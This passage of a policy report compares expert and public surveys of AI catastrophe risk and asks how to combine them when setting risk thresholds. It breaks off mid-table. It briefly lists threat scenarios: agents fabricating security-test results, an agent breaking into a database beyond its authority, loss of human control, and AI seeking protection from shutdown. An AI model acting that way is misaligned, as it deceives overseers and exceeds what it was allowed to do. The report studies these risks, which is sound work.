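The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track how their beliefs change. The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which, over a five-year period, AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. Forecasters considered one world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median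 expert gave these answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That matches the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate is about 12 times higher under rapid progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

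These conditional estimates are more useful for setting a threshold than a single probability of catastrophe. A regulator who wants one figure still has to decide how likely each scenario is, but can revise that judgement as evidence comes in without asking the experts every question again. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

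LEAP also asked about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about extinction, but here they were slightly more pessimistic. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyber attacks.

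Both groups put the chance of it happening by 2031 at one in four, if it happened at all. Multiplying the two figures gives the experts an overall chance of about 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although their definition should have produced a lower one because it required a million deaths rather than 50, with the same $100 billion alternative.

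The Delphi figures are higher partly because that study also counted intangible harms and losses that build up over many events, while LEAP asked about one event. The use of means instead of medians probably explains more of the gap, since Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over how much probability to put on the catastrophic level. But the Delphi figures may simply be too high. Whether AI already appears to exceed a proposed limit of, say, 1% depends on which panel's estimates are used.

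### Australia's bands of deaths

Some experts find it easier to place a harm in a band than to give a percentage. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI regulation, used bands when it surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law for its 2025 *AI Legislation Stress Test*. The charity's submission to the Australian government, *Horizon 2* (2025), sets out the method and main results.

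The survey covered five threats:

- an AI agent that does its job badly, for example by inventing the results of a security test
- an agent that exceeds its authority, such as by breaking into a database to finish some market research
- misuse of freely downloadable models after someone removes their safeguards
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of how to make weapons
- loss of human control

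For each threat, the experts first judged how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than 9 deaths, more than 18 casualties or a cost of over A$20 million. They then judged how bad the harm would be if it occurred. "Catastrophic", the top band, started at 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion.

The experts thought that misuse of downloadable models and badly performing agents were the most likely to cause harm, with a median answer of "likely or probable". They rated loss of control as the most severe harm, with a median answer of "catastrophic". More than 93% of them considered the government's existing measures against loss of control inadequate.

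The best-known result concerns dangerous capabilities. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Australians for AI Safety's press release for the exercise, reports that experts rated the consequences as "severe", which it defines as 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or a cost of $2 billion to $20 billion. Another 42% chose "catastrophic".

The experts judged how much harm the threat would cause if it occurred, so this is not a forecast that AI will kill hundreds of Australians every year. The 42% is a share of the experts, not a probability, so a regulator can't multiply it by "likely" to get a risk. It is also unclear whether the band covers deaths in a single year. The press release counts deaths per year, but *Horizon 2* gives the same upper boundary of 1,000 deaths without "per year". Over five years, that could change the toll by a factor of five.

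A catastrophe starts at a million deaths in the Delphi study and at 1,000 in the Australian bands. But Australia has only about 27 million people, so 1,000 deaths there is equivalent to around 300,000 worldwide. Adjusted for population, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about three, which is small by the standards of this field.

The two exercises are not independent, however, because Saeri contributed to the Australian report and its lead author, Greg Sadler, co-authored the Delphi paper. Agreement between the exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected panels. According to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, the Australian authors have offered their methods, threat definitions and scenarios to regulators and security agencies so that others can repeat the assessment. A government that repeated it with participants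 it chose itself would learn how much the results depend on who takes part.

### Whether to trust the experts

Critics have focused on the AI Impacts survey, largely because it got so much press. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected several complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited, but he declined after reading the questions. Some questions asked people to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from the conferences that focus on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Others noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders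 in the effective altruism movement.

Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that AI Impacts had widened its list of conferences to get a more representative sample. She added that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues held a wide range of views. Only about 14% of those invited took part, so the results could be considerably biased. Critics' surveys have the same problem. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the 99,516 researchers with published AI papers who were invited in 2024, a response rate of about 4%.

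More fundamentally, O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that forecasts treat researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, named by 11%, while only 3% named existential risk. They see this as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives.

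The result shows that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main worry. This is consistent with the earlier survey, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 5% estimate matters more for setting a threshold, because a limit on a rare catastrophe can't depend on whether it is anyone's main concern.

Vague outcomes are a more serious fault, and better design can fix part of it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when. LEAP's scenarios cover the last two points by describing AI's abilities in a particular year. The Delphi study gave concrete examples for each level of severity, but one participant still asked whether to count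 all the harm that AI causes or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients and leaves them less likely to get a transplant. If the alternative is a blood test that those patients' insurance won't cover, the flawed formula may do no additional harm. Organisers need to choose one baseline and state it, because a risk that is large in total may add very little to the harm that would happen without AI.

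The hardest problem is that nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before. For human extinction that rate is zero, so an estimate should start from zero. It can still rise from there. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so people would see a rate of zero whether the risk was high or low. Engineers also estimate the chance of reactor accidents that have never happened, by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Dietterich similarly wants funding for a careful analysis of each risk, and doubts that most people who fill in a survey do one.

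A good record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good estimates of extreme risks either. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts had no proven forecasting skill, and that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved within a few years. Tiny probabilities are also very hard to check. If a forecaster gives each of 100 separate disasters a 0.1% chance and none happens, the forecast looks successful, but there would be a 37% chance of the same result if the true figure were 1% each.

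LEAP partly addresses this problem by asking the same people about the near future. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects that figure to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Anyone can check these forecasts within months. Forecasters who do well on such questions over several years will deserve more trust on AI than those who do badly. Their skill may still not carry over to catastrophes, so a regulator who relies on them would be wise to set limits that would still be adequate if the estimates were several times too low.

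## Where the public and experts agree and differ

Most claims about a gap between public and expert opinion on AI rest on separate surveys. These usually differ in wording, date and definitions as well as in who answered, so a gap between their results may have nothing to do with expertise. For example, the Delphi experts could count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, while the September 2026 polls asked the public about the destruction of humanity. A few researchers have asked both groups the same questions. They found that experts expect far more good from AI than the public, but the two groups share many fears, and experts consider some dangers more likely than the public does.

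### Ratings of the same scenarios

The most detailed comparison is *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 German adults from a panel that matched the population. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

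On average, experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). But the groups tended to like and dislike the same things. The correlation between their good-or-bad ratings across the 71 statements was 0.855, where 1 would be a perfect match. Experts rated some statements higher than the public did and others lower, as these five show.

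| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Good or bad (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| escapes human control | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 39 / −15 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 55 / 25 | 56 / 58 | −22 / −46 |

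Experts were much more confident than the public that AI would not destroy humanity or escape control. They were also more certain that criminals would misuse it, and considered that outcome worse than the public did.

The public's score of −43 for the destruction of humanity is hard to take literally. Respondents earned about one euro for a ten-minute questionnaire, and many were probably expressing a general attitude to AI. In their discussion, Brauner and colleagues describe the public as more negative than experts about this statement, but their averages show that experts were more negative.

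Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so chance could move an expert average by roughly 25 points either way. The 56-point gap on the likelihood of AI destroying humanity is too large to be due to chance, but the 10-point gap on the personal risk from criminals could easily be. The researchers also recruited some of the experts through their own contacts, and the experts answered in English while the public answered in German.

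### Whether to build AI that can feel

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about a possible red line, AI that could perceive and feel, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain.

Researchers and the public made similar forecasts. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such a system would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the median member of the public gave 30% and 60%. Full forecasts fitted to each person's answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

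The groups differed much more over what to do.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public who agree | Researchers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 59% | 46% |

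Different expectations about whether such systems are possible therefore don't explain the gap over building them. Different beliefs about danger may explain some of it, but the gap in those beliefs, shown in the last row, is only about half as large as the gaps over building and regulating. The statement about safeguards didn't specify the risks or who would face them, so some of the 85% may have been thinking of harm to people and others of suffering in the AI itself.

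### General hopes and fears

The largest comparison is less precise because it asked mostly about broad feelings. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted in the second half of 2024. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences. The adult sample represents the country, but the expert results represent only the people who replied.

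| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Very worried about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very worried about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Very worried about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
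| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public and experts differ most on AI's benefits and its effect on jobs, and barely differ on bias, false information, personal control and distrust of companies. About six in ten of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, so many experts share the public's desire for regulation.

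These answers are now two years old. The closest successor is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a survey from April and May 2026. In it, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over 20 years. The gap between experts and the public looks much smaller than Pew's, but that doesn't show that opinions have converged, because the institute's public panel consists largely of especially engaged people from earlier studies. Experts and the public again agreed on a specific harm, with 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

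### Numerical estimates of extinction

Numerical estimates seem to be the best way to test whether the public fears catastrophe more than experts do. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. About 13% of respondents answered exactly zero.

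The mean is high because a minority gave very large numbers, and nobody can balance them by answering below zero. Some people who answer 50% probably mean they have no idea. Rethink Priorities warned that the mean could mislead and recommended that reports show the whole distribution.

AI researchers' answers in the AI Impacts survey are also skewed (median 5%, mean 16.2%). Unlike the public's question, theirs also covered "severe disempowerment" and set no deadline. The public's median estimate was three times the researchers', but its mean was only 1.6 times theirs, and the most common public answer was lower than the researchers' median. A headline that compares the public's mean of 26% with the researchers' median of 5% exaggerates the difference.

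A bigger problem is that the public's estimate depends too heavily on how researchers ask for it for regulators to base a limit on it. When Rethink Priorities earlier offered verbal options instead of percentages, an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". In the public survey that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. Researchers then showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in a "1 in X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

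There is strong evidence that the public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general, but the public was less pessimistic about a smaller and more clearly defined disaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the public's median was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

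### A warning from a lecture hall

Survey results can depend more on who takes part than on whether they are experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Soares wrote the study with the physicist who moderated the discussion.

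Before Soares spoke, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, around ten times the AI researchers' median. People who knew little about the subject started with estimates similar to those of self-described experts, so the experts in the room were probably as unrepresentative as the rest of the audience. Before the talk, 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys with the same wording.

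The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their views may not represent the public's. A government that surveyed people at open meetings on extinction risk could also mistake their views for the public's.

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) put the same questions to 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans. Their respondents were also self-selected, recruited through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a site where people trade survey answers. Of the public respondents, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, as did 46% of practitioners. In the Pew surveys, 35% of the public and 15% of experts expected a negative effect over the next 20 years. The questions differ, but the results are far enough apart to suggest that Loakman and Lin attracted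 critics of AI in both groups. Their comparison is still useful where the two groups differ very widely, but their percentages shouldn't be treated as any country's opinion.

### Disagreements about likelihood, severity and fairness

When the public and experts give different answers, they may disagree about how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or who should bear it. Regulators need to know which, because better evidence can settle a dispute about likelihood but not one about fairness.

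To find out whether the public and experts disagree about likelihood, researchers should ask both groups for the probability of a precisely defined event by a fixed date, then wait to see who was right. The question about 50 deaths or $100 billion takes this form, and the two groups disagreed on it. They did not disagree about the likelihood of AI that can feel, though they differ over policy.

To test whether the public and experts disagree about severity, researchers should ask both groups to suppose that an event has happened, so that its probability no longer matters. They could then ask whether it was worse than a disaster of known size, such as an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. Brauner and colleagues partly did this by asking how good or bad each development would be "should it come true". But they didn't specify the size of any harm, so two people who rated "misused by criminals"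 differently may have imagined different crimes.

To find out whether the public and experts disagree about who should bear a harm, researchers should keep its probability and size the same and vary who gains and who loses. The 11-country survey on AI and jobs varied the gains in this way, but only with public respondents.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence on the same point. It found that experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining for workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The study compared 401 ordinary people with 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and policy world, and 38 forecasters with strong track records (beSpacific, 2026). The public may want bigger programmes because they think society as a whole should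 carry more of the cost of job losses, or because they expect more job losses. In the Pew surveys, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts. The policy answers alone can't separate these two reasons.

None of these studies asked both groups how much risk they would accept for a stated benefit, as SARA asked Australians. This comparison matters most for setting a threshold, and without it nobody knows whether experts would accept the 1% chance of catastrophe that half of SARA's respondents refused.

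### Whether the public lacks information

Many specialists say the gap exists because the public doesn't know enough, a view researchers call the knowledge-deficit model. If it were right, people who know more about AI would think more like experts.

In the Pew surveys, a third of the public were unsure whether AI would help or harm them. The public also expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast was that models would manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, reported a model that could already do so. Better information on this point would probably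 make the public think dangerous AI more likely.

Other evidence counts against the model. About 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) studied how people judge the risk of an AI that helps with financial decisions. People's knowledge of finance had no direct effect on how risky they thought the AI was, though it did affect how much a humanlike manner influenced them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 Americans, who read expert-checked scenarios based on real AI failures. They identified a wide range of risks, although earlier work had suggested that many people knew of only a few.

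Studies disagree on how education relates to concern about AI. In its review of earlier work, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes people with less formal education as more apprehensive about AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people with more education, and more knowledge of ChatGPT, saw greater risks.

More information can shift people's views of AI in either direction, depending partly on who provides it, so it doesn't necessarily bring the public closer to experts. At the Harvard event, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate after the talk and none lowered it, which took them further from the typical AI researcher. In the Swiss citizens' assembly, by contrast, members became more favourable to AI on average.

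### Control, consent and fairness

Psychologists who studied nuclear power in the 1970s found that the public could judge a technology differently from experts without being wrong about the facts. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked League of Women Voters members and a group of risk experts to rank the 30 activities and technologies from the acceptable-risk survey by danger. The League's members ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League's members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They feared it because they could imagine an enormous accident, and because it was new, involuntary and hard for them to control. Later work on nuclear waste, which Brauner and colleagues cite, also found that attitudes and moral values shaped people's views of the risk more than knowledge did.

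Some of the evidence on AI fits this pattern. Loakman and Lin found that 4% of the public, compared with 31% of practitioners, thought companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Technical knowledge doesn't settle whether writers should have a say in how their work is used for training. Brauner and colleagues found that experts and the public gave nearly the same risk rating to AI that decides on hiring and dismissal, but the public disliked the idea about twice as much.

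Brauner and colleagues also measured how strongly people's views of AI's risks and benefits predicted their overall opinion of it. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts but only twice as much for the public, which may mean that the public gives more weight to risk than experts do. However, the public's answers to different questions were so closely related that many people may have just liked or disliked AI and answered every question accordingly.

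The Pew surveys are harder to explain by a difference in values alone, because experts were as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives. The two groups may instead have similar values but be in different positions. Starr found that people accept more risk when they choose an activity and when it benefits them. AI experts chose to work with AI, and three-quarters of them expect to gain from it personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Loakman and Lin likewise suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest over copyright, since quicker access to data can help their careers.

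Differences in values better explain the disputes over consent and building AI that can feel, while a lack of information better explains the public's forecasts of slow AI progress. Differences in who stands to benefit probably contribute to both experts' optimism and the public's caution.

### Divisions among experts

Experts differ by employer as much as they differ from the public. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies and 59% of the US public. University and company experts presumably know similar amounts about AI, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the public's distrust. The gap between the two groups of experts may arise partly because people who distrust companies avoid working for them.

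Views also differ by gender. In the American surveys, 63% of men and 36% of women among the experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. The mix of men and women in each group therefore can't explain most of the gap between experts and the public in those surveys. It may explain some of the gap in the German study, where 78% of the experts were men.

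Experts also differ by field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 63% of AI experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Experts who knew less about such ideas were less concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety research may make people worry, or worried people may seek it out. The more concerned experts knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning, so neither group clearly knew more overall. Still, 77% of the experts surveyed agreed that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously.

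Experts who agree about how AI will develop can still disagree about its effects. Karger and colleagues found that the variation in experts' forecasts of AI's economic effects came mainly from disagreement about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less from disagreement about how soon they would arrive.

If a regulator asks experts where to set a limit, the answer will depend on which experts it invites. A panel drawn mainly from AI companies would probably trust companies' safeguards more than a panel of academics would.

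## Ways of combining public and expert judgement

Anyone setting a limit has to combine public and expert judgement, and there is no standard way to do it. As of January 2026, no published set of AI risk thresholds was universally accepted as authoritative, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

Existing efforts combine public and expert judgement in four ways. The first is to ask the public how much risk is acceptable and experts how large the risk is. The second is to survey specialists, open a consultation to everyone, and analyse the answers together. The third is to bring interested parties together to negotiate. In the fourth, experts draft a limit and other people are asked to endorse it. The methods differ most in who makes the final decision, and that is not always who appears to make it.

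### A public limit and an expert estimate

The simplest approach follows the distinction that HSE drew for nuclear power, in which specialists estimate a risk and the people who bear it decide whether to accept it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) builds this into a procedure for certifying AI systems. It uses δ (delta) for the failure rate that society will accept from a system in a particular use. Society has to set δ through public deliberation before anyone tests the system. Testers can't work it out from the system's behaviour or training data, and the developer may not choose it. Engineers who follow IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, likewise settle how safe a system must be before they design it, because that determines what evidence they will need.

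According to Ziosi and colleagues, the criteria for acceptable risk in general risk management are also chosen during planning, before anyone identifies or analyses a risk.

In principle, this method gives the public the final decision. But it requires the public to put a number on the risk it will tolerate, and no citizen panel on AI has so far been asked to do so. Researchers who want to compare public tolerance with expert estimates therefore have to infer the number. Some instead use a limit from another industry, as Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, did in UQ News (2026) when the Delphi study of AI risks came out.

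### Where the figure of 4,000 comes from

The best-known inference of this kind is Noetel's claim, based on the SARA survey, that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than Australians will accept. The accepted level comes from the 94% of respondents who wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. For the risk, Noetel cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Noetel compares the 4,000-fold figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day, and adds that AI is 30,000 times riskier than flying according to AI experts' estimates.

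Noetel doesn't state how many people a catastrophe would kill or show the calculation, but readers can work backwards. A risk 4,000 times as high as aviation's would mean 600,000 expected deaths a year, or 45 million over the 75 years to 2100. Expected deaths are the average toll, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

As an illustration, which is not Noetel's own calculation, suppose there is a 2% chance that AI kills 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, at some point in those 75 years. That amounts to 16 million expected deaths, or about 213,000 a year, roughly 1,400 times aviation's 150. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the ratio would be about 14,000. The published figure of 4,000 lies between the two, so neither death toll alone explains it.

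Noetel's team probably added two risks together. The 2% and 12% look like answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophe", defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as its organiser explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI was about 0.4%, and the specialists' was about 3%. Adding the expected deaths from extinction to those from catastrophe gives figures close to both of Noetel's ratios.

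| Basis | Chance and death toll by 2100 | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, a tenth of humanity dies | 2% of 800 million | 213,000 | 1,400 |
| Illustration, everyone dies | 2% of 8 billion | 2.1 million | 14,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (reconstruction) | 0.4% of 8 billion plus 2% of 800 million | 640,000 | 4,300 |
| Specialists, 2022 (reconstruction) | 3% of 8 billion plus 12% of 800 million | 4.5 million | 30,000 |

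The reconstruction is a guess, but it matches both ratios, which would be quite a coincidence if it were wrong. It counts extinction twice, since an extinction is also a catastrophe, but removing the double counting only lowers the ratios to about 4,000 and 28,000.

If the reconstruction is right, about two-thirds of the expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' estimates come from a 0.4% chance of extinction, the hardest part to check. Researchers writing in Scientific American doubted that such predictions help policymakers. They preferred to set up a hypothesis and try to disprove it. Disproving it would mean AI might pose a real extinction risk.

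The 2022 forecasts also depend on when people expected powerful AI to arrive. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that, by 2070, AI could replace human labour cheaply and completely, or transform the world to a similar degree. The median expert forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey were 2% by 2100 under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Counting only the minimum toll of 800 million deaths, these forecasts imply about 1,400 and 7,100 times as many expected deaths as aviation causes.

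The other figure in the comparison, 150 deaths, is just as uncertain. It is aviation's annual total, so it depends on how much people fly as well as how safe flying is. At a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight, 150 deaths correspond to about 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year. If a year of living alongside AI counted as one flight for each of the world's 8 billion people, the same standard would allow about 270 deaths, and the ratio would fall by nearly half.

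The result changes far more with SARA's bargain question, in which half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even for enormous benefits. Against a 1% limit, a 2% risk is twice what people will accept, not 4,000 times. Neither question is obviously the right one to use.

The claim that experts' estimates exceed what the public accepts is much more robust than the figure of 4,000. AI would meet the aviation standard only if the superforecasters' estimate were thousands of times too high. But the size of the gap depends mainly on the researchers' choice of survey question, death toll and period. Neither the public nor the forecasters chose the comparison, so in practice the researchers make the final judgement.

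### Whether expected deaths are the right unit

Expected deaths are useful because they put frequent small harms and rare enormous ones on the same scale, which makes it possible to compare air crashes with a pandemic that may never happen. But the measure depends on several assumptions that many people would reject.

It treats 150 deaths a year for 75 years as equal to a chance of about 1 in 700,000 that everyone dies in that time. Britain's nuclear regulators instead set a separate limit for large accidents. A May speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives a further reason to treat extinction separately: output and populations recover even after very large economic shocks, but nothing recovers from extinction. The speech cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of such a catastrophe over the coming century. Someone who cares about the people who would otherwise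 have been born will think that 8 billion deaths greatly understates the loss.

Expected deaths also leave out harms that kill nobody. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. That forecast adds nothing to expected deaths without an estimate of how many people the new regimes would kill. The Delphi study's percentages cannot be converted into expected deaths because they mix deaths with other harms.

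Averaging over a century also hides when the risk occurs. The same experts' 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, if progress is rapid, comes to around 1.8 million expected deaths a year until then. Their 10% chance by 2100 comes to 1.1 million a year when spread over the whole period. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model this year needs the estimate for the years to 2030.

Expected deaths can roughly show whether a risk is near a familiar standard. If the risk differs from the standard by a factor of 1,000 or more, the faults of the unit probably don't change the conclusion, but they could easily change it if the factor is two. A threshold meant for regular use should therefore state separate probabilities for harms of different sizes, as the nuclear limits do, and treat extinction and the loss of political freedom each separately.

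### Surveying experts and consulting the public side by side

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of how to set AI thresholds, and it combined an expert survey with a public consultation. Participants were not asked for any numbers, which avoids the problem of a common unit. The team came from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD's AI policy observatory, and the University of Oxford.

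They invited 379 people to take the survey in September and October 2024. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. After three deadline extensions, 166 people had taken part and 116 had finished. About a quarter worked in academia and roughly a fifth each in government, companies and civil society. Almost half lived in the United States or Britain.

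The experts rated 98 statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). A mean near zero can indicate indifference or an even split. These are the mean scores for who should set thresholds, who should advise, and what the thresholds should be based on.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
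| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Input from academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Input from civil society | 1.28 |
| Input from intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| Input from AI companies | 1.12 |
| Input from the people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| Input from the public | 0.66 |
| Base risk thresholds on expert opinion | 0.63 |
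| Base them on limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Base them on a comparison of costs and benefits | 0.59 |
| Base them on the everyday risks that people accept | −0.02 |

The experts wanted the public to have some input, but less than any other group on the list, including AI companies. Some commented that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from deciding how much risk to accept.

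Experts could support basing risk thresholds on revealed preference or on surveys of the level of risk that "a diverse set of experts" considers acceptable, but no statement proposed asking the public what level it considers acceptable. The low score for everyday risks therefore doesn't show that experts reject surveys like SARA.

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence the people who set them (1.54). They thought companies might play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). They wanted a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25) and different risk thresholds for different harms (1.22). They supported somewhat less strongly the rule that the risks in between should be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) (0.90).

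The experts were divided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should block deployment. They agreed that thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a system (1.22), but the statement that current estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds the limit scored 0.00. They were firmer about red lines, which the survey defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They thought a company should pause development and deployment of a model that crosses a red line until it no longer does (1.27), though this is much easier to support before anyone has named the capability.

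Experts from companies were less enthusiastic than the others about several constraints. Schuett and colleagues list five statements with particularly large gaps.

| Statement | Private sector | Other experts |
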